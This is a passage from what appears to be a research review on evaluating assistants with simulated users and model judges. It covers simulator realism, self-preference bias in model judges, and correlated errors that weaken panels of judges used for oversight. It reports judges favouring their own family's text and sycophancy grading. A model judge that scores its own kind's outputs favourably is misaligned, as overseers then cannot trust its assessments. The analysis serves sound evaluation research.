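The researchers then tuned the simulator so that its shares of correct, incorrect and "I do not know" answers matched the students'. They also added the parts one at a time to measure what each contributed.

| Simulated reader | Correct | "I do not know" | Overall divergence from students | Correlation with students' gains |
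|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 91.6% | 0% | 4.95 | −0.06 |
| Personas added | 90.2% | 0% | 4.90 | −0.04 |
| Memory added | 77.6% | 0% | 4.61 | 0.07 |
| "I do not know" added | 52.9% | 38.6% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Stated probabilities added | 38.2% | 30.8% | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| *Students* | *35.2%* | *24.1%* | | |

Personas, the most common way to make a model act like someone else, had almost no effect. The large fall in divergence is less impressive than it looks because the measure is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes very large when a simulator never gives an answer that people do give. Correct and incorrect answers account for only about 0.3 of the initial 4.95, and the missing "I do not know" answers account for the rest, so allowing that answer at all would have removed most of the divergence.

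The last column matters more for ranking replies. Stated probabilities brought the overall shares very close to the students' but did not change the correlation with their gains. A correlation of 0.26 explains about 7% of the variation in how much the students learned, and the researchers measured it against the same students whose answers they had used to design and tune the simulator.

### Why the right average can hide the wrong topics

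Suppose students gain 80 points from an article on black holes and 20 from one on frogs, while the simulator gains 20 and 80. Both average 50, but the simulator's results rank the articles in the wrong order. Tuning the simulator to match the overall shares of answers can't prevent this, because those shares don't show which topic each answer came from.

Balog and Bakken flipped their simulated pupils' correct answers at random until the average score matched the children's. The correlation between which questions the simulated pupils and the children found hard was then close to zero. They had more success when they limited the model's memory, letting it note at most four facts from the text and answer only from those. This brought Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite within about three percentage points of the children's average, but its correlation with the children on question difficulty was still only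 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two separate groups of children. Random guessing reached 0.41, presumably because true-or-false questions are easier than multi-answer ones for both guessers and children.

A simulator that is inaccurate on individual topics might still identify the better of two assistants when an evaluator averages over many topics. The second human study in *KnowledgeGain* examined this possibility. The researchers used the simulated reader to choose training articles for a small news-writing model, keeping those with a positive simulated gain. People recruited online then took the tests before and after reading articles on 20 topics by this model and a rival system.

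| | Rival system | Model trained on selected articles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before reading | 0.410 | 0.424 | not given here |
| Correct after reading | 0.855 | 0.881 | .032 |
| Raw gain | 0.446 | 0.457 | .695 |
| Normalised gain, people | 0.719 | 0.777 | .048 |
| Normalised gain, simulated | 0.330 | 0.378 | .040 |

The simulator picked the right winner on normalised gain, and its difference between the systems (0.048) was close to the human one (0.058). But its gains were about half the human level, and its gains for individual topics correlated only weakly with people's. Getting one comparison right is also weak evidence, since guessing would succeed half the time. Moreover, the winner's advantage in the human data barely reaches significance on normalised gain and disappears on raw gain.

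The study also doesn't show that the simulator's selections caused the improvement. The human comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting articles, because the rival agent-based system hadn't been through the same training. The researchers did compare training on selected and unselected articles, and the average gain was 0.168 with selection and 0.149 without. But that comparison is circular, because the simulator that selected the articles also produced the scores.

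The human study avoids circularity because real people took the test. The simulation still uses an answer key instead of a judge. The key also puts simulated and human gains in the same units, so the researchers could see that one was half the other. A judge's novelty rating of 0.8 can't be compared with a human rating until someone collects one.

### Users who are too alike and too true to type

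Evaluators average scores over many simulated users, partly in the hope that individual errors will cancel. This works only if the simulated users differ from each other as real ones do. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated people with respondents to the international World Values Survey. The simulated opinions varied less than the real ones on every question and had about 24% of their variance. All the simulated people gave the same answer about violence against other people.

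Other set-ups produce much more variety. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), the simulated respondents' variance ratio was 0.84 to 0.85, compared with 0.72 for a random forest, a standard statistical prediction method. Language models therefore do not inevitably produce too little variety, and an evaluator should measure variety in the simulator being used.

Simulating every user with the average belief can make a belief-shift score too high or too low, depending on where the real beliefs lie. Suppose half of parents give the retraction a probability of 0.1 and half give it 0.9, and the simulator puts everyone at 0.5. With a likelihood ratio of 9, the simulated parents all score 0.53 bits. The real parents score 0.74 and 0.10, an average of 0.42. The simulated score is too high, and it doesn't show that nearly all the benefit goes to the parents who started at 0.1. If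 the real beliefs were split between 0.5 and 0.9 and everyone were simulated at 0.7, the score would be slightly too low.

One remedy is to ask the model for the whole spread of answers in a group. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that, for poll questions, this gave less overconfident and more accurate results than having the model pose as one respondent after another. An evaluator could ask what share of hesitant parents have heard of the retraction and draw simulated priors from the answer. This helps with one belief at a time but doesn't show which beliefs go together in the same parent, and *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated people's answers to different questions were too consistent with one another.

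Detailed profiles can restore some variety, but the simulator may then follow them too closely. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, gave models the profiles of real people from three surveys on misinformation, two American and one South Korean. The profiles covered demographics, attitudes, media habits and the people each respondent talked to. For false health claims, the profile explained 83% of the variance in simulated belief and 7% of the variance in real belief. Part of that gap arises because Choi and colleagues averaged many models' answers, which removes noise that a single person's answer contains.

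The pattern of errors is harder to explain away. Simulated belief depended heavily on attitudes such as trust in science and hardly at all on respondents' social contacts, even though those contacts helped predict what real people believed. Belief in a health claim and willingness to share it were also more closely correlated for simulated people (rank correlation 0.93) than for real ones (0.61).

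The model may therefore simulate a parent whose card mentions low trust in science as believing every vaccine myth and doubting every fact about measles. Replies that correct these stereotyped beliefs, like the earlier one explaining that measles is contagious, then score too high. Replies that address a belief particular to the parent, such as one based on a neighbour's story, score too low because the simulated parent never held it.

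### Would an untuned model do better?

Most simulators are chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and be helpful. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that this training is the source of many of these failures. They recommend base models, which have only learned to continue text. Such text comes from many people, so a base model's next message u in a conversation c can be written as a mixture over possible speakers z:

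p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

The model in effect picks a plausible speaker and writes what that speaker would say. Training a model to be an assistant pushes it towards a single voice, whatever the conversation suggests about the speaker.

To test this, they compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in seven families of open models, using Reddit threads, two collections of chatbot conversations and two sets of task dialogues. Base models predicted human messages about as well as their own output, while tuned models predicted their own output very well and human messages much less well. Generated messages were also scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched the range of human ones. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on the Reddit and chatbot data, and tuned models scored well below that. Base models also gave more varied replies to the same conversation.

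A simulator can give away more of the prior than a real user would. In a travel-planning task, the simulated user had a private list of preferences. When the assistant opened by asking how they were, the human and the base model just said they were fine, but the tuned model also asked for outdoor seating and places that were careful about COVID. Tuned models expressed three to seven times as many preferences per message as people did. The true gap is probably smaller, because the tuned models copied the wording on their list, which made their preferences easier for the labelling model to spot. Still, an assistant that receives the user's needs in the first message has an easier job than it would with a real person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks and also found that the simulators volunteered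 more information at the start.

This is good evidence that base models sound more like people, but much weaker evidence that their knowledge matches people's. Kang and colleagues concede that both kinds of model "struggle to 'unknow' what they know", since base models are trained on Wikipedia too. Base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, though usually less often than people make them. They also go off topic and lose track of the speaker's aims in long conversations, so the best results overall came from having a base model write several candidate messages and a tuned model choose one.

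Kang and colleagues are exploring how to extend the pair to knowledge, with the tuned model estimating how likely a user with a given background is to know a fact and blocking the fact accordingly. For an evaluator, this doesn't solve the problem but shifts it to the accuracy of those estimates. If the tuned model estimates that 80% of hesitant parents know about the retraction, then 80% of the simulated parents will know about it.

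### When the judge's knowledge replaces the user's

Even when given an accurate prior, a judge may grade the reply against its own knowledge. Research on scientific ideas suggests this could happen. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether machine learning ideas were novel. The original ideas came from conference papers whose novelty most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The less original ones came from papers whose novelty reviewers had criticised, or from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

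In some runs the judge also received abstracts of five related papers, which helped surprisingly little. To see why, Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which GPT-5.4 had been right without the abstracts and wrong with them. In five of these cases, Claude had generated the idea being judged. Without the abstracts, the judge used what it had learned in training and dismissed these ideas as already known. When given the abstracts, it checked each idea against the five papers, found no complete match and called it novel. The prompt probably encouraged this by defining novelty in relation to the papers supplied. Ten hand-picked cases can't show how common either behavior is, and the judge's own knowledge led to the right answer in these five because the researchers had selected cases it got right without the abstracts.

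A judge's broad knowledge is a sensible standard for the novelty of a scientific idea, where "novel" means new to the field, but the wrong standard for what is new to a parent. A judge that falls back on its own knowledge will treat the retraction as already known and give a lower rating to the reply that explains it, even if the card says that the parent has never heard of it. A judge that relies only on the card may instead give a reply credit for novelty when it says that measles is contagious, because no card lists everything a person knows. Sternlicht and colleagues did not test judges on users' priors, so both errors are inferences from how the judges handled papers. An evaluator could test for them by having the judge rate the same reply with cards that differ in a single fact and checking whether the rating changes as it should.

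Small changes in the question can matter as much as the card. When GPT-5.4 was asked which of two ideas, one human and one generated, conference reviewers had judged novel, it chose the human idea in 93.5% of pairs. When the prompt asked only which idea was novel, that fell to 40.9%. But a third version, which asked which idea the reviewers had judged *more* novel, also made GPT-5.4 less accurate than the researchers' standard prompt. Naming the audience, for example by asking what this parent would find new, therefore does not reliably make a judge adopt that audience's point of view.

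## Do model judges favour text like their own?

A judge can read the user's stated prior correctly and still misjudge a reply because a model like itself wrote it. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate text from itself or its model family higher than the text's quality warrants. Measuring this bias requires a separate measure of quality, which is hard to get. If a judge prefers its own reply about the MMR vaccine to another model's, the judge may be biased, or the reply may be better.

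Soon after researchers began using models as judges, Zheng and colleagues (2023) described a tendency for judges to favour their own text, which they called self-enhancement. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly. That same year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered an explanation that does not require recognition. They argued that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text whose next word they find easy to predict, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

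Later work finds that some judges favour their own text and others mark it down. Nearly all of this work concerns judges from the same model family as the model that wrote the reply. In an informativeness evaluation, the judge may share a family only with the model that wrote the user's beliefs, which makes the effect of the bias less obvious.

### Taking quality out of the comparison

One way to control for answer quality is to compare a model's judgments with those of outside judges. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models answer the same 500 instructions. Each model then picked the better of the pair's two answers to each instruction. Three outside models did the same, and their combined verdict served as the gold judgment. The DBG score is the win rate of a model's answers under its own judgments minus their win rate under the gold judgments.

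For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The gold judges gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, with a DBG score of −2.2 points, even though it rated them higher than Llama did.

Small models had much higher DBG scores. Against the same Llama model, the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points and the one with 14 billion scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger judges are less biased, but a judge too weak to tell good answers from bad would produce the same pattern without any favouritism. If it picked at random, its own answers would win 50% of the time. If the gold judges gave those answers a win rate of 10%, the DBG score would be 40 points.

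*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a similarly wrong answer from another model of about the same ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that this correction attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

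Writing style probably explains some of the rest. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' answers in the same style, the DBG score of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. The gold judges are models too, which leaves some doubt about the scores. Their combined verdict matched human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, and the subtraction cancels out any preference they share with the judge.

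Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compare answers of equal quality instead. Their method has five steps:

1. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 models' answers to 100 prompts from 0 to 10.
2. Two answers to the same prompt count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25.
3. Each of the 20 models, acting as judge, compares its own answer with every equal one, in both orders. The researchers record how often it picks its own both times.
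4. The judge does the same for equal answers by two other models, one of which the researchers have named in advance as the target.
5. The bias is the first rate minus the second.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other end, picking its own answer in 19.3% and the target in 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured their rivals', and three showed no significant bias either way.

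The fourth step doesn't remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. The definition counts each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so the baseline is half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for judges that follow the order of presentation, but a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still get a positive score. The distorted ranking is the same whether the judge prefers its own answers or long ones, but the remedy differs, because hiding the author's identity doesn't remove a preference for length.

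The negative scores are ambiguous too, because GPT-5 and Gemini judged which answers were equal. If those two overrate Claude's answers, the rivals' supposedly equal answers are actually better, and Claude is right to pick them. Human experts' groupings agreed with the automatic ones on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs, so such errors are possible.

### One table, read two ways

A table of scores by judge and model can also separate bias from quality without a gold standard, if the evaluator compares the right cells. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. Judges saw answers from other models in their own family, but never their own. The table shows average scores, with a win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

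| Family | Own judge's support for it | Own judge's support for the other three | Other judges' support for it | Gap within own judge | Gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

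The gap between a judge's support for its own family's answers and its support for other families' answers reflects answer quality as well as favouritism. Across the four families, this gap correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers. The Yi judge supported Yi's answers about as much as other families' answers, even though Yi's were the weakest of the four. The other judges gave Yi's answers only 0.421, and the Yi judge gave them 0.076 more. The Qwen judge had a large gap, but about half of it arose because Qwen's answers were the best.

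The last column shows the gaps when only the judge changes and the answers stay the same. All four gaps are positive, and they average 6.7 percentage points. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for quality using the verdicts on which two human annotators agreed, the same-family effect barely changed. The 6.7-point average is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a well-known leaderboard, though the leaderboard's win rates measure something slightly different.

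Familiarity may account for much of the effect. On average, judges assigned each token (a word or part of a word) about twice as high a probability in their own family's answers as in other families'. Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the same-family effect by 61%. This fits the perplexity explanation but doesn't prove it, since some third factor could make text both easier to predict and more likely to be favoured.

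The 6.7 points may be an underestimate. In 55.4% of comparisons, the judge picked a different winner when the answers changed places. Awuni and colleagues scored these cases as ties, which removes any family preference along with the effect of order. But current judges are usually more stable than this, so neither figure can safely be applied to them.

### Are some judges harsher on their own family?

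Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, applied a similar calculation to newer judges. GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each judged whether a model's reasoning had given way to a user's false claim. For each judge and model, the researchers took the share of responses labelled sycophantic, subtracted the judge's average across models and the model's average across judges, and added back the overall average. The result, called the residual, is positive if the judge is harsher on that model than expected from the judge's strictness and the model's behaviour.

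The GPT judge was lenient on its own model by 4.3 points, the Claude judge was harsh on its own by 7.7 points, and the Gemini judge was neutral. Islam and colleagues found no significant overall effect of model family on these labels, and they interpret the Claude result as the judge grading its own outputs slightly more strictly.

That interpretation is doubtful, because the Gemini judge alone could produce both results. It labelled 31.1% of Claude's responses sycophantic, against an average of 46.0% for the other two judges, and 70.1% of GPT's, against 42.5%. The residuals for each model sum to zero across the judges, so one unusual judge pushes the others in the opposite direction. Here, that makes the GPT and Claude judges both look harsh on Claude and lenient on GPT. With only three judges, one outlier can therefore make the GPT judge appear to favour its own family and the Claude judge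 appear to disfavour its own.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) also reports a judge that seems harsher on models like itself. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview graded three generations of Gemini models and rated its own generation 0.057 points more sycophantic on a five-point scale, after adjusting for the type of prompt and the safety instructions. But this comparison uses only one judge, so it can't separate bias from real differences between the generations. The same judge was 0.34 points stricter than DeepSeek V3, but because every response came from a Gemini model, it could be stricter towards Gemini models or stricter in general.

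*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest range of scores. It converted each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players from wins and losses, and compared the rating each judge gave itself with the average rating the other judges gave it. On the ArenaHard benchmark, the difference ran from −38% for GPT-4o to +90% for GLM-4-Flash. On a second set of 100 prompts, it ran from −21% to +56%. The sign shows whether a judge rated itself higher or lower than the others did, but the percentages are hard to interpret because Elo has no natural zero. The same 100-point gap is 10% of a rating of 1,000 but 20% of a rating of 500.

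The reference point here is the other judges' opinion, which UDA, the remedy the paper is named after, also relies on. UDA trains a small neural network to adjust the result and weight of each comparison so that the judges' ratings move closer together. This narrowed the second range to between −15% and +4%. It also raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81, which is better evidence because those rankings came from people. Zhang and colleagues concede that if most judges share a bias, moving towards the consensus could reinforce it.

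### What happens when the judge is told who wrote it

Chae and colleagues gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a list of 200 ready-made story elements. Each model made 30 selections of 20 elements. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality and three other qualities. Because the models had written none of the text, a judge could not favour its own writing style.

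When the selections were unlabelled, GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher than other models', and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. Most of these differences reflected how good the selections were and how severe the judges were. After Chae and colleagues allowed for both, and dropped two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two adjacent scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Individual judges still varied a good deal around that average, so an evaluator who uses only one can't assume it is neutral.

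Next, the researchers told the judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Scores were 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the other label, and the selection's true source had no detectable effect. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label. Six of them scored selections higher with the "own" label than with no label, and lower with the other label than with no label.

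The effect was smaller for full research proposals, which the judges scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The novelty result is the most relevant here, because a model that judges the novelty of replies gives a similar kind of rating. An evaluator can easily leave out explicit labels, but may overlook that when a model writes a reply and grades it later in the same conversation, the format also marks the reply as the model's own.

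In the unlabelled experiment, each model's choice of story elements followed a recognisable pattern. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet judges did not favour selections that resembled their own. Together with the token probabilities in Awuni and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that judges respond more to familiar wording than to familiar choices.

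### Choices can be familiar too

Research on search engines complicates that conclusion. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, used four Gemini models to judge lists of search results. Language models had reordered some of the lists. What the researchers call oracles had ordered the others using human assessors' relevance labels, with or without deliberate mistakes. The passages predated the widespread use of AI writing tools, so the judges could not be favouring text written by models.

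| Ranking of 2019 search results (1 is best) | Human assessors | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible order according to human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Order chosen by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |

The judge reversed the order of the two rankings, which Balog and colleagues describe as a significant bias towards model-based rankers. Part of the reversal was inevitable because the oracle used the same human labels that produced its human score. Any judge that disagreed with those labels, including a second group of people, would probably have rated it lower. The experiment also can't show whether the judge prefers its own family or language models in general, since all the model-based rankers came from Google. It does show that the judge agreed more with the ranker than with people.

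In a separate test, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote human passages and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged both versions. The rewritten passages did not get higher relevance grades. Here the judge favoured a model's choices but showed no preference for its wording, which is the reverse of the pattern with story elements.

The difference probably comes from the tasks. A ranker and a relevance judge both assess whether a passage helps with a query, while choosing material for a story and scoring the result for originality are more loosely related. Judging informativeness is closer to the search case, because the simulator sets what the parent doesn't know and the judge identifies what would be new to the parent.

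### When the judge's family wrote the beliefs

Suppose Claude plays the worried parent and writes the card that lists the parent's beliefs. Assistants from other developers write the replies, and Claude grades them for novelty. None of the replies come from the judge's own model family, so the effects above don't apply directly. Even if a preference for its own card led Claude to add 0.1 to every rating, the ranking would stay the same. Claude's authorship of the card does harm only if it affects some replies' ratings more than others or keeps a false belief on the card from being noticed.

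A model judge may rate a simulated user as more believable when a related model wrote that user's beliefs. The closest evidence is in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which compares models' descriptions of their own behaviour with outside ratings of that behaviour. Model judges' ratings tended to agree with the self-descriptions, but human ratings of the same samples did not. The length, formatting and enthusiasm of the responses did not explain this tendency. Using several model judges or reversing the order of presentation would not remove it, because the judges share it.

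Similarly, a model asked to judge simulated parents could rate them as realistic when people would not. In the psychometric experiment, however, models described themselves, so applying its result to simulated users is an inference.

The wording of the card could also affect replies unequally. Suppose one of the assistants is also Claude. Its reply is more likely than the others to echo the phrasing of a card that Claude wrote. A judge that mistook familiar phrasing for familiar content would rate the reply as less new, while ordinary self-preference would raise the rating. None of the experiments above varies the author of the card and the author of the reply together, so they don't show whether the net effect would be to raise the rating, lower it or leave it unchanged.

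Similar choices about what to explain could affect scores more than similar wording. Suppose the simulator wrongly represents the parent as not knowing that measles is contagious. An assistant from the same family may make the same mistake and explain contagion at length, and the judge would then score the explanation as new information for the parent. The assistant gains by matching the simulator's picture of the parent, much as a model-based ranker gains by matching the judge's idea of relevance. Balog and colleagues tested this kind of agreement for search results, but not for beliefs. The higher score would also be an example of correlated errors, because it would come from a shared mistake about parents and would not require the judge to favour any model's text.

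Labels could also lead a judge to favour its own text. If the simulator and the judge share one conversation, the judge may trust the card more because it appears as the model's own earlier statement. Chae and colleagues labelled only the item that the judge was scoring, so they did not test whether a label on background information has a similar effect.

Some of these risks remain without a judge. For a belief-shift score, the simulator reads the reply and outputs a posterior. If text that is more predictable to the simulator shifts this posterior more, replies from its own model family will have a larger effect. The same could happen with tested gain if a simulated reader understands or remembers such text better. In both cases the bias would come from the reader, so marking the answers with a fixed key would not correct it. The token probabilities that Awuni and colleagues measured make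 this plausible, but their judges chose the better of two answers rather than updating beliefs.

An evaluator can test the effect of the card's wording with little work. People write down a parent's beliefs once, and two models from different families rephrase them without changing the facts. The judge then rates the same replies against both versions. If the ratings of one family's replies change more than the others', the card's wording is distorting the comparison.

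## Do different models share the same blind spots?

A judge can favour no author's text and still miss the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the card for the worried parent wrongly lists the parent as having heard about the retraction of the MMR study. To avoid self-preference, the evaluator has chosen a judge from another developer. If this judge also treats most hesitant parents as aware of the retraction, it will not flag the error.

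Hiding the author's name or standardizing the writing style can reduce favouritism, but neither supplies facts the judge lacks. The harm from those gaps depends on how often the two models are wrong about the same things.

Take an invented example in which a simulator and a judge each answer yes-or-no questions about what parents believe, and each gets 20% of them wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the questions. For errors that are related, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

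both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. At a correlation of 0.39, both models are wrong on 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16, or about 10%, of the questions.

| Correlation (invented example) | Both wrong | Simulator's errors that the judge misses | Errors among answers they agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 20% | 5.9% |
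| 0.39 | 10.2% | 51% | 12.7% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 100% | 20.0% |

In the middle row, the judge misses half of the simulator's errors. If an evaluator discards every answer on which the two models disagree, 12.7% of the remaining answers are still wrong, compared with 20% before the check. The error rates are made up, but the correlation is the average that Kohli (2026) measured between pairs of real judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

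### Counting the mistakes two models share

How often two models agree is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes, because accurate models agree mostly by both being right. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on about 82% of them even if their errors were independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs agreed on 60% of these questions on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers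 are more tempting than others. The paper acknowledges that its measure ignores this.

When two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regressions showed an increase of about 13.5 points on Helm and about 5 on Hugging Face. Some pairs were alike for no apparent reason. For example, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

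They also used the most accurate model from each company as an answer key for the others. Each key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as right when they matched its own. This looks like self-preference but can happen without it. The keys also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions the key models had missed. In the same way, a judge could score an assistant too low if the assistant understood parents better than the judge does.

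Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also takes account of how confident the models are:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option when each draws its answer from its own stated probabilities. Expected agreement is the probability that two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly, their expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 41%. If their observed agreement is 70%, κ is 0.49.

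Goel and colleagues had nine open models mark other models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

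They call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves, but the results don't establish a preference. Each judge relied on its own knowledge to grade, so shared mistakes alone would produce the pattern, as they did with Kim and colleagues' answer keys.

The same paper reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same band. Harder questions explained little of the rise in similarity. This evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests, but it agrees with Kim and colleagues' result that better models err more alike, so an evaluator who picks the two best models available is probably picking two with similar errors.

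### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli, a researcher at Apple, asked how useful a panel of judges is. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct. The nine judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On 1,000 items, the judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

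Kohli recorded each judge's errors, computed the correlation for all 36 pairs and put the average, φ, into a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish devised for surveys:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ).

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five judges already provide 1.96, and adding more similar judges can't raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

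Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of sentence problems and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two replies. The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which the judges keep their individual error patterns at each level of difficulty but vote independently.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
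| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better reply (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time. More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, which requires the correct labels, and using a standard method that infers each judge's reliability from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual panel and one whose judges erred independently. A third method, which weights judges by how their errors correlate, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

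Panels can still be useful. Kohli used human labels to identify the best judge, and an evaluator without labels wouldn't know which one to pick. On the first task, the panel beat the average judge by about 4.5 points, so using a panel gives some protection against choosing a bad judge. But agreement among all nine judges doesn't make a verdict nearly certain. They agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

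Errors were almost as correlated between models from different developers (about 0.39) as between models from the same developer (about 0.44). The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

How difficult the items are for people explains little of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation dropped to 0.06. Difficulty for models could explain more. Some of the shared errors are also debatable. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the set where people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had given the panel's answer. But on the 179 items where at least 80%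 of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

### Would a judge of another design err elsewhere?

Kohli's nine judges are all general-purpose language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared such judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. It tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five graded essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria that human raters had also applied.

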